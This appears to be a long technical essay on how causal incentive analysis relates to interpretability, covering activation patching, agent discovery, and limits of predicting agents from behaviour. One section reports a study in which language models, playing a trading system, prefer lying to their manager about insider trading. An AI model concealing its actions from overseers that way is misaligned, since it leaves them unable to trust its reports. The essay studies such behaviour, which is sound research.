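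These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, which give 16 pairs of base and source, so a test on XOR can't tell many hypotheses apart. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which is consistent with the idea that a more demanding task allows fewer explanations. But the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid subnetworks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should have to show why.

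They also question whether a unique explanation is needed. If two explanations both predict what the model will do and let an engineer change it, the choice between them may not matter. It matters more for safety claims of the form "the model does not compute this quantity". With 159 perfect placements, a researcher who finds one that omits the quantity can't assume that the others omit it too.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether the activations of one model's variants are more similar to that model's activations than to the other's. If this comparison does not distinguish the models, the score is near 1.

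To calibrate this, they wrote six algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and built 100 networks for each. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with one another on average, and 0.01 with the counting ones. On the John-and-Mary task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two. A high score between two models would let researchers study a small model in place of a large one, though they would still have to work out what the small model does. For language models, the method works only if someone has already found the circuit, because it requires knowing which parts are safe to alter.

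### Naming a node and finding one

Incentive analysts are used to stating their assumptions, because every missing arrow in a diagram is one. Interpretability researchers could do this more. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions that researchers rely on, often without stating them. For activation patching, these include the assumptions that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways and that the patch does not activate dormant ones. For causal abstraction, researchers assume that the correspondence between activations and the simple model's variables still holds under intervention. An incentive analyst would want such a list beside every accuracy score, along with the maps allowed, the inputs tested, and the score on a network with random weights.

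It also helps to ask which interventions are allowed. Analysts have to ask this when assessing value of control, because the result changes if the agent may choose a variable's equation and not just its value. In a network, the set of source inputs determines which hypotheses a test can separate, as it did with (4, 5, 6) and (2, 4, 7). The class of maps determines which swaps count as interventions on one variable.

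Someone used to influence diagrams can mistake labelling a variable for finding it. In an influence diagram, the node called "opinions" stands for opinions because the analyst says so. If a researcher labels 256 directions in layer 7 of a network "x + y", the label is a hypothesis, and a good score supports it only to the extent that rival labels fail on the same directions. For the adding network, the researcher should therefore also test x, y, z and the other sums on those directions, using numbers that the search did not use.

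A missing arrow also means something different in a network than in a drawn diagram. The simple model has no arrow from z to S. In a drawn diagram, this would mean that z has no influence on S. In the network, the activation that corresponds to S may depend on z and even correlate with it. The missing arrow means only that whatever information the activation carries about z makes no difference to the output. An analyst can test this by swapping in activations from source inputs with the same x and y but a different z.

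Researchers who move from networks to influence diagrams are prone to the opposite mistake. They know how much work it takes to establish that a node in a network means what its label says, whereas in a drawn diagram it does so by definition. They can then easily forget that the arrows, which they used to read from the code, are now guesses about the world.

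## Frozen networks and agents that adapt to a change

A researcher who patches a component changes one value in one run and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Many incentive questions assume that the agent knows about the change and can choose a new policy, or that training can adjust the policy to it. Both fields write the intervention as do(M = 0), but the two assumptions can give different numbers. Confusing them is probably the easiest mistake to make when moving between the fields.

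### One intervention, two answers

Forcing M to 0 in the D-M-Y system reduces the last equation to Y = -D. This is the same score that Farquhar and colleagues' method gave with D = 0 as the default. An agent that stays at D = 1 scores -1, while one that chooses again picks D = 0 and scores 0.

The -1 is what the agent's present behaviour would yield if M stopped responding to it, and noising M produced the same number. The 0 is what the agent could get once it knew that M was stuck, and we would predict that it would then switch from D = 1 to D = 0.

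Compared with the original utility of 3, the fixed agent loses 4 and the adapting agent loses 3. An agent that adapts optimally never loses more than a fixed one, because it could always keep its old policy. The loss with the policy held fixed is therefore an upper limit on the loss for an agent that adapts optimally.

Suppose again that D = 1 means the recommender shows polarising posts and M = 1 means users' opinions have shifted. An engineer installs a filter that keeps opinions from shifting, so M stays at 0. The deployed recommender keeps showing polarising posts and earns -1. It stops showing them once the company retrains it with the filter in place. An engineer who tested only the deployed system would conclude that the filter has no effect on whether the recommender shows polarising posts.

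The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the recommender has a third option, push notifications, which earn 2 and shift opinions by a route the filter does not cover. Without the filter, it chooses polarising posts, which earn 3. With the filter on, the deployed system does not shift opinions and so passes the test, but the retrained system switches to notifications and shifts them again.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call a change pre-policy if the agent can take it into account when choosing its policy, and post-policy if it comes after the agent has settled on one. They credit the distinction to Lewis Hammond and colleagues. Patching a trained network is always post-policy. Incentive analysis uses both kinds of change. Control incentives and response incentives concern changes under a given optimal policy, whereas value of information and value of control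 let the agent choose a new policy.

### Giving each rule its own node

A mechanised causal graph can show that an agent would change its policy, which an ordinary causal diagram cannot. It adds a node for each variable's mechanism, the rule by which the variable depends on its direct causes. In the D-M-Y system, the mechanism of M is the equation M = D, and the mechanism of the decision D is the agent's policy. An arrow from M's mechanism to D's mechanism means that the agent would adopt a different policy if M worked differently. The system has this arrow because replacing M = D with M = 0 changes the best decision from 1 to 0.

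Kenton and colleagues explain the two levels by imagining that the agent faces the same situation many times. A change to a mechanism applies every time, so the agent can learn about it, whereas a change to an ordinary variable applies only once, after the agent has finished learning and can no longer adjust.

They use these graphs to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it knew that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

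### Discovering an agent by experiment

In one of the paper's examples, a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not.

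Going right earns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 on average. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the same choice earns only 0.3:

| Chance that the cheese is on the right | Going right | Going left |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 per cent | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The method takes a system like this one, without labels, and works out which variables are decisions and which are utilities.

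1. Choose the variables, and settle how to measure and change each variable and each mechanism. Here the mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

2. Test every ordered pair of nodes. Hold all the other nodes fixed, vary the first node of the pair, and check whether the second changes. If it does under any setting of the others, draw an arrow. When the cheese moves and the mouse has had time to learn this, the mouse goes left instead of right, so an arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy. Raising the chance of slipping from 25 to 75 per cent also reverses the better choice, so the ice has an arrow to the policy too.

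3. Find out which arrows between mechanisms are what Kenton and colleagues call terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two tests. It must remain when the variables that W affects stop responding to W, and it must disappear when the variables that V affects stop responding to V. The cheese's arrow passes both. U affects nothing else, so the first test removes nothing. If the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, the mouse has no reason to react to where the cheese is. The arrow from the ice fails the first test, because a mouse that gets cheese wherever it stands has no reason to react to the ice.

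4. Label the variables. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. All others are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The experiments show that D is a decision, U is a utility, and X matters to the mouse only as a means. The analyst can now base the causal influence diagram, D → X → U, on this evidence instead of relying only on a guess about who is choosing what.

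Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right diagram under strong assumptions. The agent must respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms, and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic rule linking a variable to its causes. Each agent's decisions and utilities must also form a connected group, separate from those of other agents. A human and a robot assistant that share a utility violate this last assumption, so the method merges them into one agent.

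The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. In a model with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct, the blueprint is the decision. If the analyst leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led someone to make a different thermometer. Kenton and colleagues consider each answer reasonable for its choice of variables.

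### Two diagrams the method corrects

Everitt and colleagues' remedy for the content recommender is to reward it for predicted clicks, and their diagram shows no control incentive on users' opinions. The remedy looks less safe in a mechanised graph. If the click predictor learned from past users, a change in how people's opinions react to posts would change the predictor, and a recommender trained on the predictor would change its policy too. The mechanised graph therefore contains a path from the mechanism for opinions, through the mechanism for predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, say this can be interpreted as the recommender influencing people in a goal-directed way.

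The ordinary diagram looks the same whether or not the predictor learned from such data. They therefore conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no arrow points to any mechanism other than a decision's. They think this is often a fair assumption, but an analyst has to check it, and a learned reward is an obvious place to look for a violation.

Paul Christiano raised the other case, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its actions. One part of the system, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another part, the actor, uses these predictions to choose actions. If the analyst draws the actor as a chance node, the only decision is the critic's prediction and the only utility is its accuracy. The diagram then shows no control incentive on the reward, although the whole system is built to increase it. The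 method of Kenton and colleagues identifies two agents here, but the criteria for control incentives cover only single-agent diagrams. The analyst therefore has to draw a coarser diagram that treats the two as one agent, and this diagram shows the incentive on the reward.

### Why patching one trained network is not enough

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps working as before, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. They likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The finished policy is generally not an agent, because its weights no longer change.

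The method therefore needs at least two policies to compare, one chosen under each version of the environment. The second policy can come from retraining, or from an agent that can learn of the change, as a person can when somebody tells them.

A single trained network supplies only one policy. A researcher can patch every activation, but the weights that define the policy stay the same, so patching can't show how the policy would adapt to a change in the environment. Later layers sometimes compensate for a disabled component, but they do so with the same weights. Leaving a patch in place permanently creates a new policy, but the researcher chose it, and it isn't the one that training would have produced.

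Two networks can have identical weights and always choose D = 1, even though one learned this from being rewarded with Y and the other from copying a demonstrator who always chose 1. Because their weights are identical, every patching experiment gives the same result on both. If M is then forced to 0 and each network is trained further by its original method, training favours a switch to D = 0 in the first, while the second continues to copy the demonstrator. The patching results could not have predicted this difference.

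Retraining can also give a wrong answer. If the first network never tries D = 0, it keeps earning -1 and never learns that D = 0 would earn 0. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this limit in small language models trained from scratch on puzzle games, for which the researchers could calculate the best decision exactly. Reinforcement learning made the models switch more where switching was the better choice and less where it was not, but only if a model was already trying the right action. A policy that stays the same after retraining may therefore reflect poor exploration rather than a lack of incentive.

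How an agent adapts to a change also depends on its training algorithm. According to a summary in the Causal Incentives group's paper list, Eric Langlois and Everitt found that two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, make different causal assumptions about their environment, and that these assumptions determine how a user's interventions affect the learned policy. An analyst therefore needs to specify the algorithm when asking what an agent would do after retraining.

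### Models that adapt while they run

A language model can read that M is stuck at 0 and choose D = 0 in the same run, without any change to its weights. Whether its policy has changed depends on what we count as the policy. If the policy is the whole function from prompts to outputs, it has not changed, and the model has just responded to a new observation. If it is the rule the model follows for the rest of the conversation, given what it has read so far, the sentence about M has changed it.

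Kenton and colleagues' treatment of learning gives some support to the second reading. For an algorithm that repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward, they obtain the mechanised graph by treating the earlier rounds as part of the policy for the later ones. The earlier part of a conversation could be treated the same way. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition of agency on theirs, allows for degrees of adaptation: contextual, parametric and reflective. A plain thermostat has none of these, while a self-driving car that adjusts to road conditions has the contextual kind.

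*The Reasons that Agents Act* turns the idea into a test for trained systems. It treats a system as a "policy oracle", a map from interventions on the environment to policies. The tester guarantees some outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. If it does, the system intended to bring that outcome about.

The paper applies this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far end. When other researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course. Both agents' weights were fixed, so the test measured how a fixed network responds to something it can see.

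With GPT-4, the intervention was a sentence added to the prompt. When a user asked about chewing aspirin during a suspected heart attack, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help, which seems to be the right conclusion.

Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. *The Reasons that Agents Act* suggests that the extra sentence may have made the model recognise what the instructions were for, or may have shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, a sentence meant to change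 one fact about the world changed something else about how the model handled the request. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) partly guards against this problem by checking that an agent's action changes in a predetermined direction when the decisive fact changes, and stays the same when irrelevant cues change.

An experimenter should also vary the description of a change separately from the change itself. If M is stuck at 0 but the model isn't told, a model that always chooses D = 1 gets -1. If M is stuck and the model is told, a model that adapts chooses D = 0 and gets 0. If the model is told that M is stuck but M still copies D, the adapting model again chooses D = 0 and gets 0, when D = 1 would have earned 3. Running all three cases shows whether the model is responding to what it has read or to the rewards it receives.

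Patching can help explain this kind of adaptation in a way it can't for retraining, because the adaptation happens within a run. A researcher can take the activations at the sentence about M from a prompt that says M is stuck, and put them into a prompt that says M copies D. If the model's choice changes from 1 to 0, those activations carry the information it adapts to. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) gives some evidence that models contain such information. In its experiment, a frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received a record of interventions on a system, with the names shuffled each time so that they gave no clues. A linear probe on the last layer recovered a substantial amount of information about the system's mechanism, though a probe cannot show that the model uses it.

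### Recent tests on language models

A limited search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that runs the algorithm from *Discovering Agents* on a language model. The closest is Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which changed the described consequences of a lie and measured how strongly two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, preferred to tell it. In the scenario, a trading system has acted on inside information and either admits this or lies about it in a report to its manager, Amy. Shkolnikov read the preference from the models' scores for the possible answers, before random sampling picked one.

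In some prompts, Amy already knew about the tip, so the report could not mislead her. When she did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The models' choice therefore responded to a change in what the report could bring about, which is the sort of dependence step 2 is meant to detect. The effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. With positively framed questions it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, and with negatively framed ones it was 8 points and 1 point.

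In a second experiment, the models were told that their objective was to maximise returns, and concealment would either keep the trade's gains or forfeit them. A system pursuing that objective should conceal less when concealment costs money. But with positive framing, the instruction raised concealment in both cases, by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen when the gains would be kept, and by 3 and 4 points when they would be forfeited. This suggests that the models were not simply pursuing the stated objective, but the evidence is weak. Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory because checks on whether the models had taken in the payoffs fell below standard.

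That problem is likely to recur, because the method of Kenton and colleagues assumes that an agent acts on what it learns about a change. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of language-model agents. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents came across the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 per cent of cases. In over 90 per cent of attempts on AppWorld, they saw documentation for a command that would return the whole solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7 per cent. An agent that does not react to a changed mechanism may have no incentive to do so, or it may have read about the change and failed to act on it.

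The assumption of optimal responses is also doubtful. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated models' abilities from subtasks, then measured how fully the models used those abilities towards a larger goal. Most did not use them fully.

Adaptation to a prompt is also no substitute for retraining. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared agents that adapt through their context with agents that adapt through their weights. On SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, agents that adapted through context spent fewer turns searching and reading code, while those that adapted only through weights stayed close to their original behaviour. A model that switches to D = 0 when it reads that M is stuck may therefore behave differently from one trained with M stuck at 0, so an analyst who wants to know how the trained model behaves has to train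 it.

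## Deciding whether behaviour or internals can answer a question

Researchers can't retrain an agent for every change it might meet, so they often have to predict what a trained agent will do from its past behaviour. But an agent's response to a change depends on what it expects the change to do, and its earlier choices may not reveal that. An incentive researcher might miss this problem, because an influence diagram represents the agent as a decision node with no internal structure.

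Suppose the recommender chooses posts using its own estimate of how clicks come about. Its past choices would be the same whether it had learned the true rule for Y or the simpler rule Y = 3D. If we then tell it about the filter that keeps M at 0, a recommender that learned the true rule predicts Y = -1 for polarising posts and stops showing them, while one that learned Y = 3D still predicts 3 and keeps showing them.

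### Two models behind the same behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer in such cases. They represent the agent's view of the world as a structural causal model and count any statement that follows from this model as one of the agent's beliefs. They use the model only to describe how the agent behaves, not how it works inside. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its model predicts will maximise expected utility, and that it is "grounded", meaning it is right about the effects of each decision in its training environment. The observer knows the utility and sees the agent's decisions and their outcomes in that environment.

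In their example, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The patient's blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1 and also affects the outcome. Doctors then want to use the system for patients on a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and the system may have learned either of two models, here called A and B:

| Patient type | Z without the second drug | What works without the second drug | What works with Z fixed at 1, model A | What works with Z fixed at 1, model B |
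|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | treatment 1 | neither | treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | treatment 0 | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | treatment 1 | treatment 0 |

In both models, without the second drug, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the system chooses treatment 1 whichever model it has learned. With Z fixed at 1, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients in model A and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In model B the rates are 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0, so a system that has learned model B switches to treatment 0.

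The models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, who have never been observed with Z = 1. Observing more patients of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because these types would still have Z = 0.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

The observer can partly predict what will happen when Z is fixed at 1. Forty per cent of patients already had Z at 1, so fixing it changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 worked for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half. Either treatment could work for all of the other 60 per cent or for none of them. Treatment 1 will therefore work for between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the observer cannot tell which treatment will work better.

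In general, an observer can rule out a decision d* if some other decision d does better in its worst case than d* does in its best case. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, and an agent that observes nothing before it decides, the condition is

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) > P_d*(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d*(Z ≠ z)

Here z is the value at which the change fixes Z, and each probability is the share of cases under that decision in the training environment. Bellot and colleagues prove a more general version, which also covers agents that observe something before deciding. They also prove that whenever the condition fails, some model that fits all the data makes d* at least as good a choice as d, so no analysis of the same data could rule that model out.

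Behaviour is more informative when the new situation was already common in training. With the same success rates among patients whose Z was 1, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if that group made up more than two-thirds of all patients. If it made up 70 per cent, treatment 1 would work for at least 70 per cent of all patients and treatment 0 for at most 65 per cent.

An observer can often narrow the ranges further by also seeing the agent in environments where someone fixed some of the relevant variables. But if the observer knows only that the mechanism behind Z will change, but not how, they can't rule out any decision, however much data they have from before the change.

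How much behaviour can reveal also depends on what is assumed about the system. In the medical example, the system might expect treatment 1 to do up to 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0. This limit rises to 55 points if the system's beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions). The system might also pursue a proxy, its own idea of a good outcome. The limit is then 64 points if the proxy counts at least 90 per cent of real successes as successes, and 100 points if nobody knows how the proxy relates to the real outcome. In the last case, behaviour gives no information about the choice. That case should concern incentive researchers most, because a system that has learned the wrong objective is one of the main things they want to detect.

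### Perceived fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues use the same approach to ask whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair. By the definition they use, it regards a decision about a person as fair if it expects the same utility as it would if that person had belonged to another group.

An observer can estimate the first quantity, but behaviour puts no limit on the second, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the average utility in a group is 0.7, the perceived gap can be anywhere from -0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes 0, so an observer can never conclude that the agent regards its decision as unfair. Nor can an observer conclude that the agent regards it as nearly fair, because the range is always 1 wide.

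This result depends on the definition. Behaviour does limit a narrower measure, direct discrimination, in which the person's group changes while everything else the agent observes stays fixed. Whether the decision itself changes with the gender stated on an application is a separate question, which a tester can answer by altering the application.

Perceived harm is less hidden than perceived fairness. The definition here is the probability, according to the agent's model, that a person would have done well under a default decision but does badly under the chosen one. The paper's introduction groups harm with fairness as something behaviour alone cannot reveal, but the theorem on harm supports a weaker claim, that behaviour confines it to a range. Harm is at least as large as any drop in the success rate. It is no larger than the default's success rate, and no larger than the chosen decision's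 failure rate. (The printed formula seems to use the chosen decision's success rate where its failure rate belongs.)

Before the second drug, treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 fails for 40 per cent. Based on these rates alone, the perceived harm of choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be anything from 0 to 40 per cent. In both models the perceived harm is 20 per cent, because only type 3 does well with treatment 0 and badly with treatment 1.

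### Recovering a model from the policy

A second paper appears to support the opposite conclusion. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt (2025) prove that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines an accurate model of its environment.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The probability p of moving from one state to another after a given action stays the same over time. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
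- The agent receives a goal as part of its input, and always takes the same action given the same goal and history.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 - δ times the best achievable chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

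The policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability, and the error in each estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 - p) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ)) )

For p = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error bound is √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. Halving it to 0.05 requires a depth of 201. If the agent reaches only half the best achievable chance of success at depth 51, the bound rises to about 0.14. Rare events are harder to recover. For p = 0.01 at depth 51 with δ = 0, the bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard without having learned that the event is possible.

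The tester recovers p by offering the agent a kind of bet. The agent must return to a certain state 25 times and take the same action each time. If it starts with action a, it succeeds when the transition of interest happens at most k times in the 25 trials. If it starts with action b, it succeeds when the transition happens more than k times. Each trial takes two sub-goals and the opening action adds one more, which gives a depth of 51.

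The agent's first action shows which result it treats as more likely. When k is 0, an agent facing p = 0.5 starts with b. As the tester raises k, the agent switches to a when k reaches 12 or 13. Dividing that value by 25 gives an estimate for p of 0.48 or 0.52, so the error is 0.02, well below the worst case of 0.1.

The method requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that a policy optimal only for goals one step ahead gives no information about any transition probability. If every action had the same probability of leading to a given state, any choice would be optimal whatever that probability was, so the agent's choices cannot rule out any value of p.

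They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Raising the depth to 600 reduced the error for the most experienced agents only to 0.031. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates, but the procedure still worked when the average failure rate was low.

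The experiment supports the title's general claim less than the theorem does. Each agent planned with an explicit model of the environment. The procedure had no access to that model, so recovering it from the policy was a real test of the procedure. But the experiment did not test whether agents trained without an explicit model have learned one anyway, and its environment was very small, with 20 states.

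### How this compares with looking inside

Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with interpretability work that probes a network's activations for the state of the environment, such as the positions of pieces on a board, and then intervenes on those activations to check that the network relies on that information.

The procedure has some advantages over probing. It works when the weights are private, and it applies unchanged to any agent and environment that meet its assumptions, whereas researchers may have to retrain a probe for each new network. It also avoids doubt about whether the knowledge was in the network or in the probe. It recovers how the environment responds to actions, while a probe usually recovers only the current state.

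The procedure can underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent might have a good model and plan badly with it. Its choices would then be poor evidence about the model, and a probe might do better. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Since a network computes its policy from its activations, the information must be somewhere in them too, so interpretability researchers have a reason to look for it.

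### Why the two results are compatible

Applying the procedure to the medical example shows why the results do not conflict. If the state after each treatment consists of the patient's blood pressure and outcome, the procedure would recover the probability of each combination under each treatment. Models A and B give the same probabilities, so even a perfect result could not show which model the system had learned.

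Richens and colleagues make the same point about any two variables, X and Y, in the same state. Nearly all transition probabilities are compatible with either one causing the other, so an agent can achieve every goal in its environment without knowing which causes which. The difference matters only when somebody changes the environment, for instance by fixing the value of X. Richens and colleagues cite earlier work by Richens and Everitt showing that an agent that adapts well to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. In a poster on their paper, Bellot and colleagues likewise list success at many goals and adaptation to many changes as separate conditions under which agents learn world models.

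The papers also assume different kinds of access to the agent. In one, an observer watches the medical system pursue a single objective in its training environment. In the other, a tester can give the agent any goal, including strange bets about 25 trials, and the agent has to be good at all of them. Many deployed systems do not accept goals in this form.

The procedure can also help check the assumption that an agent is grounded. The theorem concerns the true environment because it assumes the agent succeeds there. If we assume instead that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. A tester can then compare that model with the true environment.

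Neither paper shows that internals are needed to choose between models A and B. A tester could put simulated patients on the second drug, tell the system, and see which treatment it chooses. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) point out in *AI in a vat* that many different worlds look the same to an agent, so the simulation need not be very detailed. A tester could also ask the system what it would do, but Bellot and colleagues warn that its answer may not match its behaviour. Internals become more useful when nobody can stage the change realistically, or when the question is about a belief that need not affect any choice.

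Examining internals does not guarantee an answer either, since several explanations of a network can pass the same tests. But choosing between models A and B is easier than finding the one correct explanation of the whole network. The researcher would only need to find the activations that represent the expected result of each treatment and see how they change when the prompt mentions the second drug.

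### Whether goals are there to be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internals can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. They discuss a behavioural measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which scores a system by how well we can predict its decisions if we assume it is optimising a given utility. They also discuss Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera's proposal to train classifiers that detect goal-directedness from a network's internal states.

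Their main objection to the behavioural measure is that the analyst has to specify the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. Each description gives a different utility and perhaps a different score. The score can also depend on how the analyst describes the environment. If every route leads into a black hole, a mouse that moves at random can't be distinguished from one that is trying to reach it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero for any utility the system cannot affect, but whether this rule applies can depend on how the analyst describes the outcomes. With a second mouse, each mouse's best move may depend on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

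Classifiers learn from examples, so they don't need an exact definition of a goal, but two networks can pursue the same goal through very different internal processes. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might look only for yellow things and reach cheese because the yellow things around it are cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against interpretability, because the classifiers used raw weights, while interpretability researchers mostly study activations and test their findings by intervening. A network's activations on well-chosen inputs might have made its task easy to identify.

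They conclude that such measures describe how well a system fits the framework someone uses to study it. They would rather observe how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations of many agents. But simulations require modelling choices too, and they concede that today's simulations may not match how people later use these systems.

The best reply is that the score depends on the framework but is not therefore arbitrary. An analyst who has written down a goal can use it to predict what the agent will do in untried situations, and those predictions can fail. "Go to the pill" and "follow the floor" described the maze agent equally well until the experimenters separated the pill from the floor, after which only one did. If two descriptions of a goal predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, someone who wants to predict behaviour need not choose between them. Rajcic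 and Søgaard are open to much of this. They do not call the measures fundamentally misguided, and they accept using them in practice if researchers state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

The reply works less well for people who want to know whether a system "really" has a goal, for example to hold it responsible. The analyst also still has to think of the right alternatives, and one who never suspects that the agent follows the floor will not move the pill to check.

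### Choosing the evidence

The behaviour observed so far is enough to answer a question if every internal model that fits it implies the same answer. If two models fit but imply different answers, the researcher can look for a situation in which they would lead to different choices, and test the agent there if that is safe and practical. Internals are necessary when no such test is available, or when the question is about the mechanism itself.

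| Question | Evidence to use | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do in situations like those in training? | behaviour | the observations cover those situations well |
| Will it avoid a certain decision after a specified change? | behaviour, otherwise both | the observed outcomes rule the decision out, or a tester can stage the change |
| How does it expect the environment to respond to its actions? | behaviour, otherwise internals | it accepts many goals with several steps and is good at them |
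| Does its decision depend on a person's stated gender? | behaviour | a tester can change that input alone |
| Does it regard its decision as counterfactually unfair? | internals | rival explanations fail the same tests |
| Which component carries the information it acts on? | internals | interventions on the component change the decision as predicted |
| Does it pursue the intended goal or a proxy? | both | the two goals lead to different choices in some test |
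| Does the training objective reward influence over M? | neither: a causal diagram, or retraining | the diagram has no path through M, or the equations are known |

When a question calls for both behavioural and internal evidence, each can guide the search for the other. If the medical system's activations suggest that it has learned model B, the researcher can predict that it will switch to treatment 0 for patients on the second drug, and test this on simulated patients before any real patients receive that treatment. If the system stays with treatment 1, either the researcher has misread the activations or the system does not act on what they contain.

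## How researchers have moved between the two fields

The best-documented move from studying agents to studying networks took place at DeepMind. Tom McGrath, Vladimir Mikulik and Shane Legg were three of the nine researchers who wrote the grass-and-sand maze study, and three of the five who wrote *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 study of a language model. Legg also helped write *Agent Incentives*, as did Pedro Ortega, who had worked on the maze study too.

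### Experiments on agents from the outside

Déletang and colleagues treated their agents as black boxes. They changed only the environment and the agents' positions, though they mention that a researcher could also intervene on an agent's internal state.

In the maze, when the pill was on the left, agents A and B each went left with probability 0.996. When the pill was placed independently of the floor, A's probability fell to 0.536, while B's stayed the same. The 0.536 is an average over mazes where the floor pointed to the pill and mazes where it didn't. If both kinds were equally common, A reached a pill on the left only about 8 per cent of the time when the floor pointed right.

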